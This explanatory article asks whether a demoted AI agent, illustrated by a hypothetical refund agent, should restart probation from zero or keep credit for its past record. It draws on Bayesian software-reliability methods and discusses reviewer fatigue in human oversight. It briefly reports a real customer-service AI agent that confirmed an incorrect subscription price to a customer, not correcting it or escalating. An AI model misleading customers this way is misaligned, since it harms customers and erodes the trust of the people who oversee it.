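# Whether a demoted automated system restarts probation from zero or keeps earlier credit

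## What has to be decided when a suspended system gets its authority back?

Organisations often give automated systems independence in steps. A person first checks what a new system does, and if it does well for long enough, the organisation lets it act alone. Self-driving cars came onto public roads this way, and companies now do the same with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions through other software. After a serious failure, the organisation may take the independence away, at least for a time. Engineers then repair the system, and someone has to decide how much its earlier successes still count. Those successes are evidence, but they came from a system that had a fault and that the engineers have since changed.

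### A refund agent loses its authority

For example, an online retailer might use an AI agent to answer refund requests. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm eligibility, pay exactly the authorised amount, and pass the request to a person if the customer is not eligible. These duties are close to those in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how language models grade such agents. Each request is one case, which reliability engineers call a "demand". The retailer counts a case as a failure if the agent pays the wrong person, refunds an ineligible item or pays the wrong amount.

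At first an employee approves every refund before the money is sent. This is the agent's probation, a period of supervised or limited operation that has to go well before the retailer grants anything more. The agent gets through 4,602 cases without a failure, and the retailer lets it pay refunds by itself. It now has authority, meaning it may act without a person approving each action. On its 6,000th case overall, the agent refunds an entire $1,900 order when the customer has returned only one $40 item. The retailer goes back to requiring human approval for every refund. This is a demotion, a complete or partial withdrawal of authority. Engineers trace the error to how the agent handles partial returns and rewrite its instructions. If the retailer now gives back some or all of the authority, that is reinstatement.

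Such demotions do happen. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI customer-service agent after the agent confirmed an incorrect subscription price.

When the refund agent is reinstated, its record is a log of 5,999 clean cases and one failure. A particular configuration produced that record. The configuration described in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) includes the model and its version, the software around it, the policy settings, the tools, the credentials and the operating environment. By that standard, the rewritten instructions already make a new configuration, but it is harder to say whether they make a different system.

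The retailer could use one of three rules. Under a full restart, it discards the agent's record, and the agent repeats the original probation of 4,602 clean cases. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a design close to this. The software demotes an agent on a given skill when people have to correct too much of its work, and the agent regains its authority for that skill only if it passes the promotion test again and a person authorises it again.

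Discounted credit counts the earlier record at less than full weight, so 5,999 clean cases might count as 2,000. *AgentCap* (2026), a permission system for AI agents, does something similar with a trust score between 0 and 1. One anomaly cuts the score by 30%, from its default starting value of 0.8 to 0.56, and each normal outcome then closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. The agent returns to 0.8 after 79 normal outcomes, far fewer than 4,602.

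A policy of credit after a fix restores a system's earlier record once engineers have found and removed the root cause of its failure. The reasoning is that the fault explains the failure, so once the fault is gone, the cases the system handled without error again count as evidence that it is reliable.

### What a restart resets

"Starting from zero" can mean resetting the count of recent clean cases, everything the assessor believes about the system, or what the system is allowed to do. The retailer can reset any of these without resetting the others.

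The simplest thing to reset is the tally, which goes back to zero after a failure and rises by one with each clean case. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, took their problem from the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They describe a regulator who would accept only perfect working since the last repair as positive evidence from testing. Such a regulator can still remember that a failure occurred and how many cases came before it. Resetting the whole body of evidence goes further, because the assessor then discards the failure along with the clean cases and treats the repaired system as one that nobody has ever observed.

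Authority concerns what the agent may do from now on. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks and are demoted for a single category of incident when their failure rate in that category passes a limit. The retailer could likewise require approval for partial returns and still let the agent issue ordinary refunds without it. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatic demotion for coding agents when test results or production evidence worsen, for example after a model upgrade. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates authority from capability. An agent may be able to do a task, and hold the passwords for it, when the current evidence no longer justifies letting it do the task. For Shajari, authority can shrink and recover within a ceiling that a responsible person or organisation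 sets. Old evidence supports that authority only if it is still valid and applies to the current system.

### Where 4,602 comes from

Write p for the agent's failure probability, the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen case. If p stays the same and the cases are independent of each other, the chance of a clean run of n cases is

(1 − p)^n

An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases on average has a 90% chance of handling 100 cases without a failure, a 37% chance of handling 1,000, and a 1% chance of handling 4,602. A poor system can therefore easily look good over a short run, but rarely over a long one.

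The retailer has the reverse problem, because it has seen the run and wants to know p. To estimate p, an assessor starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible values of p according to what they believe before seeing any cases. The cases then shift that spread, and the result is the posterior. Each clean case moves some probability towards low values of p, because a clean case is more likely when p is low.

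An assessor with no information can give every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight. This is a rather gloomy place to begin, since it puts the chance that p is below 1 in 1,000 at only 0.1%. After n clean cases, the assessor's confidence that p is below some limit L is

1 − (1 − L)^(n + 1)

With L at 1 in 1,000, that confidence is 63% after 1,000 clean cases, 90% after about 2,300, and 99% after 4,602. The second half of the run adds only the last nine percentage points. Littlewood and Wright obtained 4,602 for the reactor software, whose design target was a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Classical statistics, which doesn't use priors, gives 4,603. From here on, the refund agent's probation standard is 4,602 clean cases.

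This arithmetic suited the reactor better than it suits refunds. The utility company had a simulator that produced realistic emergencies in the right proportions, everyone agreed that they could tell a correct response from a wrong one, and real emergencies would be far apart. Refund requests arrive in bursts, and one broken tool can spoil fifty of them in an afternoon. It is also harder to know that a refund was handled correctly. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's service agent that handles refunds among other things, and points out that no checker can certify a whole conversation as correct. The paper's inspection counts only the failures it can confirm, so its failure rate is a lower bound.

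The definition of failure matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues ran several models through 559 simulated cases and confirmed defects in about 2% to 9% of them, depending on the model. These included defects of all kinds, such as poor service and language errors. At a 2% defect rate, an agent has roughly a 2% chance of completing 200 cases without a defect and no realistic chance of completing 4,602. The standard makes sense for the refund agent only because the retailer counts wrong payments as failures, and not milder defects.

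Even a completed probation gives less assurance than the 99% suggests. The remaining 1% of belief covers every failure probability above 1 in 1,000, including very high ones, and Littlewood and Wright warn against ignoring it. On the same assumptions, an agent that has just completed its 4,602 cases without a failure has about an 82% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one.

### The cost of restoring authority too early or too late

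Suppose the repair did not work and the agent now fails once in 100 cases. If the retailer restores authority at once, the next 1,000 refunds will include about ten wrong payments, and nobody will check them before they go out. Hsu and colleagues class executing a payment as irreversible, so the retailer can't count on getting much of the money back.

Waiting too long to restore authority also holds back good systems. An agent with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, still has a 37% chance of at least one failure in 4,602 cases. Under a full restart, each such failure sends it back to the beginning. People also have to check its work during probation, which takes about 153 hours at two minutes a case.

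The hours a person spends on review are worth it only if that person is still paying attention and catching errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. It also describes a test of 1,053 paid testers, in which the vendor running the experiment replaced one harmless request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check in place of human approval, and the work was coding in an artificial setting, so the figures may not carry over to refund clerks. The decline over a session is still a bad sign for a probation that runs to thousands of cases.

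Reviewer fatigue also makes the evidence unreliable. If the retailer logs a failure only when a reviewer corrects the agent, the agent can have a clean run because a tired reviewer missed its errors. Weber and Taneja recognise this weakness in their own promotion test and recommend planting occasional known errors to see whether reviewers notice. Where approval logs show that people accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent by the independence it has in practice, whatever its settings require.

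In an example with invented prices, a review costs the retailer $1 and a wrong payment costs $1,900. If the agent fails in 1 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches every error saves $1.90 per case on average, which justifies the $1 review, but an inattentive one who catches 13.6% of errors saves only 26 cents. If the agent fails in 1 of 100 cases, even the inattentive reviewer saves $2.58 per case. When to reinstate the agent therefore depends on its failure probability after the repair, which the retailer does not know.

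### What the failure revealed and what the repair changed

Two unknowns make it hard to estimate that probability from the old record. One is what the failure reveals about the rest of the system. The $1,900 refund may have come from a single badly worded instruction about partial returns, in which case the agent's other work is as good as it looked. Or the agent may tend to pay before properly checking eligibility, and partial returns were just the first place this lost money. Littlewood and Wright note that a failure early in testing may indicate poor production practices or an overly complicated system. They also cite evidence that individual software faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they contribute to unreliability, and that many contribute very little. Removing one of these minor faults, even perfectly, may barely change the failure probability.

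Investigation can narrow down the cause of a failure. Jiang and colleagues sort confirmed failures by cause: the model's own decision, a wrong or ambiguous policy, a faulty tool or the software around the model, the infrastructure, or a mistake by the inspector. Where they can, they replay the case and vary the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If a tool returned the wrong order total, the failure is weak evidence about the model's judgement. But a failure can have more than one cause. At Who Gives A Crap, one failure began with a typo in an email to the customer, and the agent then confirmed the wrong price when it could have corrected it or passed the question to a person.

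The other unknown is what the repair changed. Littlewood and Wright admit that their calculations leave out the worst possibility, a repair that introduces a new fault and makes the system arbitrarily less reliable. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an automatic repair process for software that screens cases for lenders. The process proposed a change that removed 287 false alarms, the visible problem, but would have made 864 of 6,696 previously correct cases wrong. A test on those older cases blocked the change.

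Jiang and colleagues took a version of their agent that passed about 95% of simulated cases and retrained it on a few hundred corrected decisions. One training method left the pass rate at 94% and cut confirmed defects by more than half. Another method, using the same corrections, reduced the pass rate to 15% because the agent handed nearly every customer to a human in the first turn. Its rate of confirmed defects still fell, since an agent that does almost nothing has few chances to make mistakes. A refund agent damaged in the same way would get through 4,602 cases without making a wrong payment.

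A full restart protects the retailer against some of this, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about what the repair left intact. But it handles the other unknown by discarding the record of the failure, which is odd for a cautious rule.

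## Is starting again from zero the cautious choice?

A nuclear regulator once wanted something very close to a full restart for a reactor's shutdown software. He was deciding on its licence by qualitative arguments, but the utility company also offered a statistical test in which the software had to handle all of 5,000 simulated emergencies. The software's target of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler shutdown system without software. Littlewood and Wright took up the problem after one of them joined discussions about what should happen if the software failed partway through the test. Once engineers had fixed the fault, the regulator wanted the software to take the same test again from the beginning. He considered this conservative because it gave no credit for earlier successes.

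### The case for a full restart

The best argument for the regulator's rule is that all the earlier cases came from the version before the repair, and the repaired version could be arbitrarily worse. The safest course is then to treat it as an unknown system, as the original was before its first test.

The rule also means that the assessor doesn't have to decide whether the engineers found the real cause or how much the fault mattered, and the company gains nothing by arguing that the fault was minor. British practice today leaves more to judgement. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) tells inspectors to expect an analysis of how a software modification affects the system's safety functions. The rigour of the work should be in proportion to that effect and to the importance of the system.

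But the regulator's rule also discards the unfavourable evidence from the failure, even though the people who built the faulty software will probably write the repair too. Littlewood and Wright doubt that even scrapping the system would justify disregarding the failure completely, because the same team might build the replacement, or the failure might mean that the problem is harder than anyone thought. ONR similarly questions the quality of the production process when independent checks find a significant number of faults.

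### How many clean cases a failure costs

Littlewood and Wright keep the whole record. After each failure, they calculate how many further clean cases would give the assessor the required confidence, assuming the repair leaves the failure probability p unchanged.

Suppose a system has handled N cases and failed on r of them. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of that exact sequence of successes and failures is

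p^r (1 − p)^(N − r)

If an assessor starts with a uniform prior, which gives every value of p the same weight, the updated belief about p is proportional to this expression and follows a Beta distribution. After a clean record, the distribution peaks at p = 0. One failure rules out p = 0, because a perfect system never fails, and moves the peak to 1/N.

With one failure in N cases, the assessor's confidence that p is below a limit L is

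1 − (1 − L)^(N + 1) − (N + 1) L (1 − L)^N

Without its last term, this formula gives the confidence after N clean cases, so the last term is the amount by which the failure lowers confidence. With L at 1 in 1,000, confidence reaches 99% at N = 6,635, compared with 4,602 for a clean record. The 6,635 cases include the failed one and all those before and after the repair.

The number of the 6,635 cases still to come depends on when the agent fails. An agent that fails on its first case needs 6,634 more, and one that fails on case 1,000 needs 5,635. If it fails on case 4,602, the last of the original probation, it needs only 2,033. An agent that fails on case 2,033 needs 4,602 more, the same number a full restart would require. If it fails any earlier, a full restart requires too few cases.

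The total rises to 8,402 cases with two failures and 10,041 with three. Suppose an agent fails on case 1,200, which leaves 5,435 to go. (The paper prints 5,335, a subtraction error.) If it fails again 2,500 cases later, it has handled 3,700 cases and needs another 4,702. For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Wright do the same calculation in hours. Meeting a limit of one failure per 1,000 hours takes about 4,605 hours without a failure, or 6,638 hours in total with one failure.

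A retailer that has just repaired its agent's handling of partial returns will probably want to test partial returns first. The utility company similarly wanted to run its simulated emergencies in batches, one type at a time, for convenience. Littlewood and Wright allow this only if the tester runs the whole set, because the first failure in a sorted batch may not be the first in a random order. Their totals still apply, because those totals depend only on the number of cases and failures. But the full set must have the same mix as real use, so 4,602 partial returns would not qualify.

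### Requiring a clean future

Confidence that p is below a limit is a poor guide to how the system will perform next. An agent with 4,602 clean cases and an agent with one failure in 6,635 cases have both just reached 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. The first has an 82% chance of completing its next 1,000 cases without a failure, but the second has only a 76% chance, because more of its probability lies at values of p high enough to make a failure likely in that many cases.

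Littlewood and Wright therefore offer a second rule, which sets a required probability that the next m cases will all be clean. I will be convenient to call this the prediction rule, and the earlier one the limit rule. After n clean cases, the probability of m more is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After one failure in N cases, it is

N(N + 1) / ((N + m)(N + m + 1))

For large N, the second expression is approximately (N/(N + m))². Each further failure multiplies it by roughly another N/(N + m), so each failure adds about the same number of cases to the total.

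For a fair comparison, Littlewood and Wright chose targets that a clean run of 4,602 cases just satisfies. One target is a 99% chance that the next 46 cases will be clean. Meeting it takes 9,229 cases in total after one failure and 13,855 after two. Even if the first failure comes on case 4,602, the agent still needs another 4,627 cases, slightly more than the original test. Another target is an 82% chance that the next 1,000 cases will be clean. Meeting that takes 9,681 cases in total after one failure, or another 5,079 if the failure comes on case 4,602. They prove that whenever the target covers more than one future case, a failed test makes the next test longer.

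They prefer the prediction rule, partly on the intuition that a failed test is bad news and should never lead to an easier test. Their stronger reason is that the people running a reactor want to know how the shutdown system will perform, which they can't learn from a limit on p.

### Passing by repeated attempts

Another weakness of a full restart is that an agent can fail several times and still pass without improving. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 1% chance of completing 4,602 cases cleanly. If the retailer resets its count after every failure, and the repairs change nothing, the agent will eventually pass, after an average of about 100 attempts and 99,000 cases. Littlewood and Wright point out that even much worse systems will pass, given enough attempts.

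In practice the danger is greatest for borderline systems. An agent that fails once in 500 cases passes only about one attempt in 10,000, and few retailers would let it try that often. A looser standard makes a lucky pass more likely. If the retailer required only 90% confidence, which takes about 2,300 clean cases, the 1-in-1,000 agent would pass one attempt in ten and the 1-in-500 agent one in a hundred.

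Keeping the count almost removes the problem. Under the prediction rule with the 46-case target, each failure adds about 4,627 cases to the total required, so an agent that fails about once every 1,000 cases keeps falling further behind. Its chance of ever passing is about 1.05%, and nearly all of that is the chance of passing on the first attempt.

### A demoted system has already passed once

Littlewood and Wright wrote about systems that fail while still on test. A demoted agent fails after passing its test, which changes the comparison. The refund agent, which failed on case 6,000, needs 635 more clean cases under the limit rule. Under the prediction rule, it needs 3,229 for the 46-case target or 3,681 for the 1,000-case target. A full restart would require 4,602, more than either rule does.

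The same is true of nearly every demoted agent. The prediction rule is stricter than a full restart only if the agent fails within 24 cases of its promotion under the 46-case target, or within 476 cases under the 1,000-case target. So the finding that a full restart can be too lenient matters mainly for systems that fail during probation or fail repeatedly. For a first failure after a long period of good work, starting from zero is the stricter choice.

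The difference grows with the length of the record. An agent that fails for the first time on its 20,000th case has already handled more than both 6,635 and 9,229 cases. If the retailer keeps the record at full weight, neither rule requires new probation, and the agent could go back to work as soon as the engineers finish the repair. On these calculations, it has a 91% chance of completing the next 1,000 cases without a failure, compared with 82% for an agent that has just finished its first probation.

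That conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the repair left p unchanged. The 20,000 cases are strong evidence about the old version, but none of them tested the new one. If the repair raised the failure probability to 1 in 100, the chance of 1,000 clean cases is about 1 in 23,000. Even a one-in-ten chance of such a repair brings the 91% down to 82%, which cancels the whole advantage the longer record gave.

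Littlewood and Wright thought it worth trying to model a repair that makes things worse, but they judged that this would not be easy and did not do it. Their assumption is cautious in one respect, since it gives the system no credit for having a fault removed. It also covers a repair that fails to remove the fault, although they expect routine retesting to catch that.

The regulator was therefore wrong to think that ignoring the past is always cautious, but the risk he feared is real. Of the three rules, only a full restart tests the repaired version of the agent with 20,000 cases. An assessor could get some of that protection with less new testing by giving the old cases partial weight. How much protection the retailer needs depends on how often repairs go wrong.

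### What if the uniform prior is too generous?

An assessor who adopts a uniform prior has stated a probability for every possible range of p, mostly without evidence, even though the prior looks neutral. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the assessor only to divide the possible values of p into a few ranges and state how likely p is to fall in each. Of the many priors that fit those statements, the method uses the one that gives the lowest probability of a clean future, given the record. This worst-case prior matters because the assessor's statements don't rule it out, even if the assessor doesn't believe it.

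To compare with Littlewood and Wright, Salako and Muhammad used three ranges: below 1 in a million, from there up to a boundary such as 1 in 10,000, and above that. They gave each range the probability it has under the uniform prior. The table gives the total number of cases, including failed ones, needed to reach a 99% chance that the next 46 cases will be clean.

| Failures so far | Limit rule, uniform prior | Prediction rule, uniform prior | Prediction rule, worst-case prior, boundary at 1 in 10,000 | Prediction rule, worst-case prior, boundary at 1 in 100,000 |
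|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 99,569 | 110,175 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 256,362 |

With the boundary at 1 in 10,000, the agent that failed once in 20,000 cases would need another 32,320. The refund agent would need another 46,320, or about 1,544 hours of review at two minutes a case. But neither agent would have gained its authority by this standard, since even an agent with no failures needs 46,861 cases.

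These totals are so large partly because the assessor starts with a pessimistic prior. The uniform prior gives a 99.99% probability that p is above 1 in 10,000, and the worst-case prior keeps that figure. A retailer with good evidence from earlier versions or from simulation could justify a more optimistic prior. The totals are best read as a measure of how much the answer depends on the prior, which matters more here than the choice between a restart and full credit.

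Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule partly because a failed test always makes the next one longer. That principle holds for the uniform prior, but the table also shows that it fails for these worst-case priors. With the boundary at 1 in 10,000, a system that first fails on case 46,861, the last of its test, needs only 5,459 more cases. With the boundary at 1 in 100,000, a system that first fails on its last case, 40,440, needs 22,127 more. Both new runs are much shorter than the original tests.

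Under some starting beliefs, a system can never recover from a single failure. Suppose the assessor's middle range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The worst-case prior can put all of that range's probability at its upper end, and then no number of clean cases will show that p is lower. For the 46-case target, recovery is impossible whenever the top of the middle range is above about 1 in 4,600. The lowest range doesn't help, because the worst-case prior puts that range's probability at p = 0, which the failure has ruled out.

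Salako and Muhammad think this reveals a claim that the evidence cannot support, rather than excessive pessimism. However long the probation lasts, the assessor can recover from a failure only with grounds from outside the record for thinking that the system is very reliable but not perfect. For the refund agent, these might include simulated refunds or the results of similar agents.

### What the failure log leaves out

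All of these totals assume that cases are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and let the chance of failure depend on whether the previous case failed. They find, as Littlewood and Wright did, that each extra failure requires considerably more testing, and that consecutive failures require even more. The retailer should therefore record when each failure happened as well as how many there were, particularly since its refund requests arrive in bursts.

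Salako and Zhao also found that a very long clean run can eventually reduce confidence. This happens if the assessor gives some probability to successes and failures coming in clusters, and does not think the system could be perfect. A run of successes might mean that the system is good, but it might also mean that the cases were easy or that the people checking them missed the failures. In one example with 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who assumed the results were independent could be 99% confident that p was below about 1 in 21,000. Giving clustering a probability of just 0.35% raised that limit to 1 in 10.

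A few isolated failures can help the agent, because they show that outcomes do not simply repeat from one case to the next. Confidence can then approach certainty as clean cases accumulate, although this may take a great many of them. The failures do not help in this way if the assessor strongly suspected from the start that outcomes cluster. Still, a retailer that deletes an old failure from the record may be deleting evidence that would have helped the agent.

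The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Some logs record which error occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

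In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 in 9 billion decisions. Whether the log gives the type of failure makes no difference to the assessor's conclusions until the monitor fails. Suppose it fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. It then needs roughly 10 trillion more to regain the assessor's confidence if the log gives the type of failure, but only about a thousandth as many if it doesn't. The 10 trillion figure also applies only if the assessor has grounds to believe that neither type of failure is vanishingly rare; otherwise, no number of correct decisions is enough.

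A less detailed log makes recovery easier. Suppose the failure was a missed danger. A sceptic can argue that a good monitor might almost never miss one, because nearly all of its few failures would be false alarms, and so a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. When the log leaves out the type of failure, the sceptic cannot argue this, and the calculation comes out too optimistic.

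The refund agent's log has the same weakness if it records only "failed", and not whether the agent paid the wrong person, refunded an ineligible item or paid the wrong amount. For records that are already incomplete, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor work through every combination of failure types that fits the log and use the lowest confidence that results.

They also limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions. Further training counts as a significant update, as does changing the threshold at which the monitor intervenes. The repair after a demotion will often be such an update. If it is, the assessor has to state how the repaired version's failure probability relates to the old version's before using the old record.

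## How can the earlier record be counted in part?

A retailer that wants to keep some of its agent's record has to decide how many new cases the old ones should count for. It can give the old cases less weight and otherwise treat them as ordinary data. Or it can keep the old record intact and ask how confident the assessor is that the repair didn't make the agent worse.

### Giving the old cases a weight

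Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed the power prior as a way to use data from an earlier study in a new one. The analyst takes the likelihood of the old data, meaning the chance of those results for each possible value of p, and raises it to a weight w between 0 and 1. For r failures in N old cases, this gives

p^(wr) (1 − p)^(w(N − r))

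The analyst multiplies the counts in the earlier record by a weight from 0 to 1, then combines them with the original prior to form the starting belief for the new cases. A weight of 0 is a full restart, and a weight of 1 counts every old case in full. At a weight of 0.1, a record of 20,000 cases with one failure counts as 2,000 cases with a tenth of a failure.

Suppose the refund agent fails for the first time on its 20,000th case and the engineers repair it. With the whole earlier record weighted at 0.1, the agent needs about 2,830 new clean cases before an assessor with a uniform prior is again 99% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000. A stricter assessor might discount the successes but count the failure in full. The total required is then 6,635, as for any record with one failure. The old cases count for only 2,000 of these, so the agent needs about 4,635 new clean cases, slightly more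 than under a full restart.

| Treatment of the old record | New clean cases, limit rule | New clean cases, prediction rule (46-case target) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full weight | 0 | 0 |
| Weight 0.1 on successes and failure | about 2,830 | about 3,065 |
| Full restart | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| Weight 0.1 on successes only | about 4,635 | about 7,230 |

### Should the failure be discounted too?

If the weight reflects how relevant the old version is to the repaired one, the failure should get the same weight as the successes, because the same version produced them. The observed failure rate then stays at 1 in 20,000, but the assessor is less sure of it. Discounting only the successes raises the rate to 1 in 2,000, ten times the observed rate.

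It also means that at any weight below about 0.10, the agent needs more new cases than it would under a full restart. At a weight of zero it needs 6,634, because the assessor still counts the failure but nothing else from the earlier record.

The failure and the 19,999 clean cases are both evidence about the engineers, so that is not a reason to count only the failure in full. A retailer that wants to be stricter would do better to choose a lower weight for the whole record and explain why.

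Equal discounting can shorten probation when the record is bad. An agent with three failures in 3,000 cases needs another 7,041 clean cases if its record counts in full, but only about 4,960 at a weight of 0.1, because its failures then count for a tenth as much. A cautious retailer can calculate the requirement at both full and reduced weight and impose the larger one, so that doubts about whether an old record still applies never shorten probation. The agent with 20,000 cases would then need 2,830 more, and the one with three failures would need 7,041.

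All this concerns only the relevance of the earlier record. Discounting a failure because engineers have removed its cause is a separate argument that depends on evidence about the repair.

### Letting cases lose weight with age

Exponential forgetting reduces the weight of each case by a fixed fraction every time a new case arrives. If a case loses half its weight every h cases, then a case from k cases ago has a weight of

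2^(−k/h)

This suits a system whose surroundings change gradually. A refund agent's customers, products and policies are different after a year, even if nobody has changed the agent.

Forgetting also limits how much evidence a record can hold. However long the agent works, the weights of its cases add up to at most about 1.44 times the half-life. With a half-life of 5,000 cases, the limit is about 7,200, and a new agent needs about 7,330 clean cases to build up the weight of 4,602. With a half-life below about 3,190, it can never reach that weight. In *AgentCap*, the trust score's 1% recovery per normal outcome amounts to a half-life of only 69 cases. At that rate, a record never counts for more than about 100 cases, far too few to tell whether an agent fails once in 1,000.

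However, forgetting discounts cases by age, which poorly reflects a sudden change such as a repair. With a half-life of 5,000 cases, the 20,000 old cases still count as about 6,760 when the engineers finish, and the failure counts in full because it is the latest case. This record already satisfies the limit rule, so the retailer would reinstate the repaired agent without testing it. The last case before the repair has almost the same weight as the first one after it, although different versions handled them. An assessor who uses forgetting therefore needs a separate discount whenever the version changes.

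### Choosing the weight

The power prior does not determine w. An assessor can set it by judgement, or estimate it from how well the records of earlier versions predicted the performance of later ones. Some methods use the new cases to adjust the weight, so the old record counts for less if the new results disagree with it.

One such method is a robust mixture prior. The assessor might start with a 50% probability that the old record applies in full to the repaired agent and a 50% probability that it is worthless, in which case they use the uniform prior. The first probability drops below 1% if the repaired agent fails twice in its first 100 cases, and rises to 99% if it has no failures in those cases.

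This method works badly when failures are rare. A repaired agent that fails once in 500 cases has an 82% chance of getting through its first 100 without a failure. The assessor would then restore nearly all of the old credit to an agent that fails twice as often as the standard allows. The mixture satisfies the limit rule after only 91 clean cases, because the uniform prior puts so much weight on high failure rates that almost any clean run counts heavily against it and in favor of the old record. Replacing the uniform prior with the assumption that the repair left the agent failing once in 500 cases raises the requirement to about 2,410 clean cases. The assessor therefore has to consider how an agent would behave after a bad repair, and can't rely on new results conflicting with the old record to reveal one.

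### How drug regulators treat earlier trials

Drug companies face a similar choice when they have results from an earlier trial of the same drug. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), allows that earlier results can form the prior for a new trial in some circumstances. Its example is Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a recurring gut infection. The main analysis of the final-stage trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled study, and the agency approved the product in 2022.

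The guidance also describes borrowing data from adults to assess two diabetes drugs in children. The disease progresses differently in children, but before using the adult data, the reviewers determined that the underlying biology was similar enough for the data to be relevant. The corresponding question for a repaired agent is what the engineers changed.

The guidance is not binding, and in June the trade newsletter Clinical Leader still called it a draft (*FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods*, 2026). According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), the guidance's central message is that companies must justify their designs. They need explicit success criteria and carefully chosen priors, especially when they borrow outside data. They also need to work out the design's error rates beforehand, often by simulation.

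The effect of the discount in the refund example can be calculated without a simulation. Shortening the test from 4,602 clean cases to 2,830 raises the chance of passing from 1% to about 6% for an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases, and from 63% to 75% for one that fails once in 10,000. The retailer has to decide whether the old record makes the more reliable kind of agent likely enough to justify the added risk of passing the less reliable kind.

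Statisticians disagree about whether that is a real gain. Some papers show that borrowing past data on untreated patients cannot improve a trial's chance of detecting a real effect under the standard control of false positives. By the same logic, no old record can shorten the test if the retailer insists that an agent with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 must never have more than a 1% chance of passing. Viele replies in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* that the answer depends on what the standard controls, and that borrowing can be the better choice when the aim is fewer false positive conclusions. For the retailer, this means counting how many of the agents it reinstates turn out to be bad. That number depends on how many repairs are bad in the first place, and old records are relevant to this.

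The retailer should decide how much weight to give the earlier record before a failure happens, because afterwards everyone involved can calculate which weight would return the agent to work by the date they want.

### How confident is the assessor in the repair?

A weight combines several doubts in one number. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for something more specific, a confidence c that the new system's failure probability, pB, is no higher than the old system's, pA. This is a no-worse-than belief, and rules in several industries rely on similar ideas. French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least equivalent to what it was, and a US company can get simplified approval for a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

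Littlewood and colleagues then find the worst-case prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, an approach they call conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the assessor knows pA exactly. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as good as the old one with probability c, and otherwise it fails every time. Its expected failure probability is therefore at most

c × pA + (1 − c) = 1 − (1 − pA)c

With c at 0.9 and pA at 1 in 1,000, the bound is 0.1009. Even if the old system never failed, the bound is still 0.1, because the assessor has left a 10% chance that the repair made things worse. The assessor hasn't said how much worse, so the calculation assumes total failure in that case.

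New testing corrects this quickly, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that pA is no higher than 0.001, and c is 0.9. The bound is 0.111 before any testing, 0.005 after ten clean tests and 0.00104 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.001, however many clean tests follow, because the assessor has never said that either system might be better than that.

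The assessor can remove this limit by assigning some probability to the old system being perfect. If that probability is 50%, the bound after 10,000 clean tests falls to about 1 in 27,000. A demoted agent can't benefit from this, because its failure rules out perfection. Its assessor needs a fuller description of how good the old version probably was, and that version's record can help provide it.

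The hardest part is finding a value for c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had stated a numerical value. For bug fixes, they suggest 0.5 would be cautious, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse.

### Why certain improvement can still mislead

An assessor who is certain that the repair did no harm might take the old agent's posterior as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is too optimistic once new testing begins, even though it seems cautious because it gives no credit for any improvement.

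A repair that improves a bad agent can also make it harder to detect. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the old agent was equally likely to be perfect or to fail in one case in ten, and the repaired agent completes 100 cases without a failure. If the repair left the failure probability unchanged, this run almost rules out a bad agent, and the expected failure probability drops to about 1 in 376,000. But if the repair would have cut a bad agent's failure rate to one case in 100, such an agent would have a 37% chance of completing the run. The assessor then can't rule it out, and the expected failure probability is about 1 in 373.

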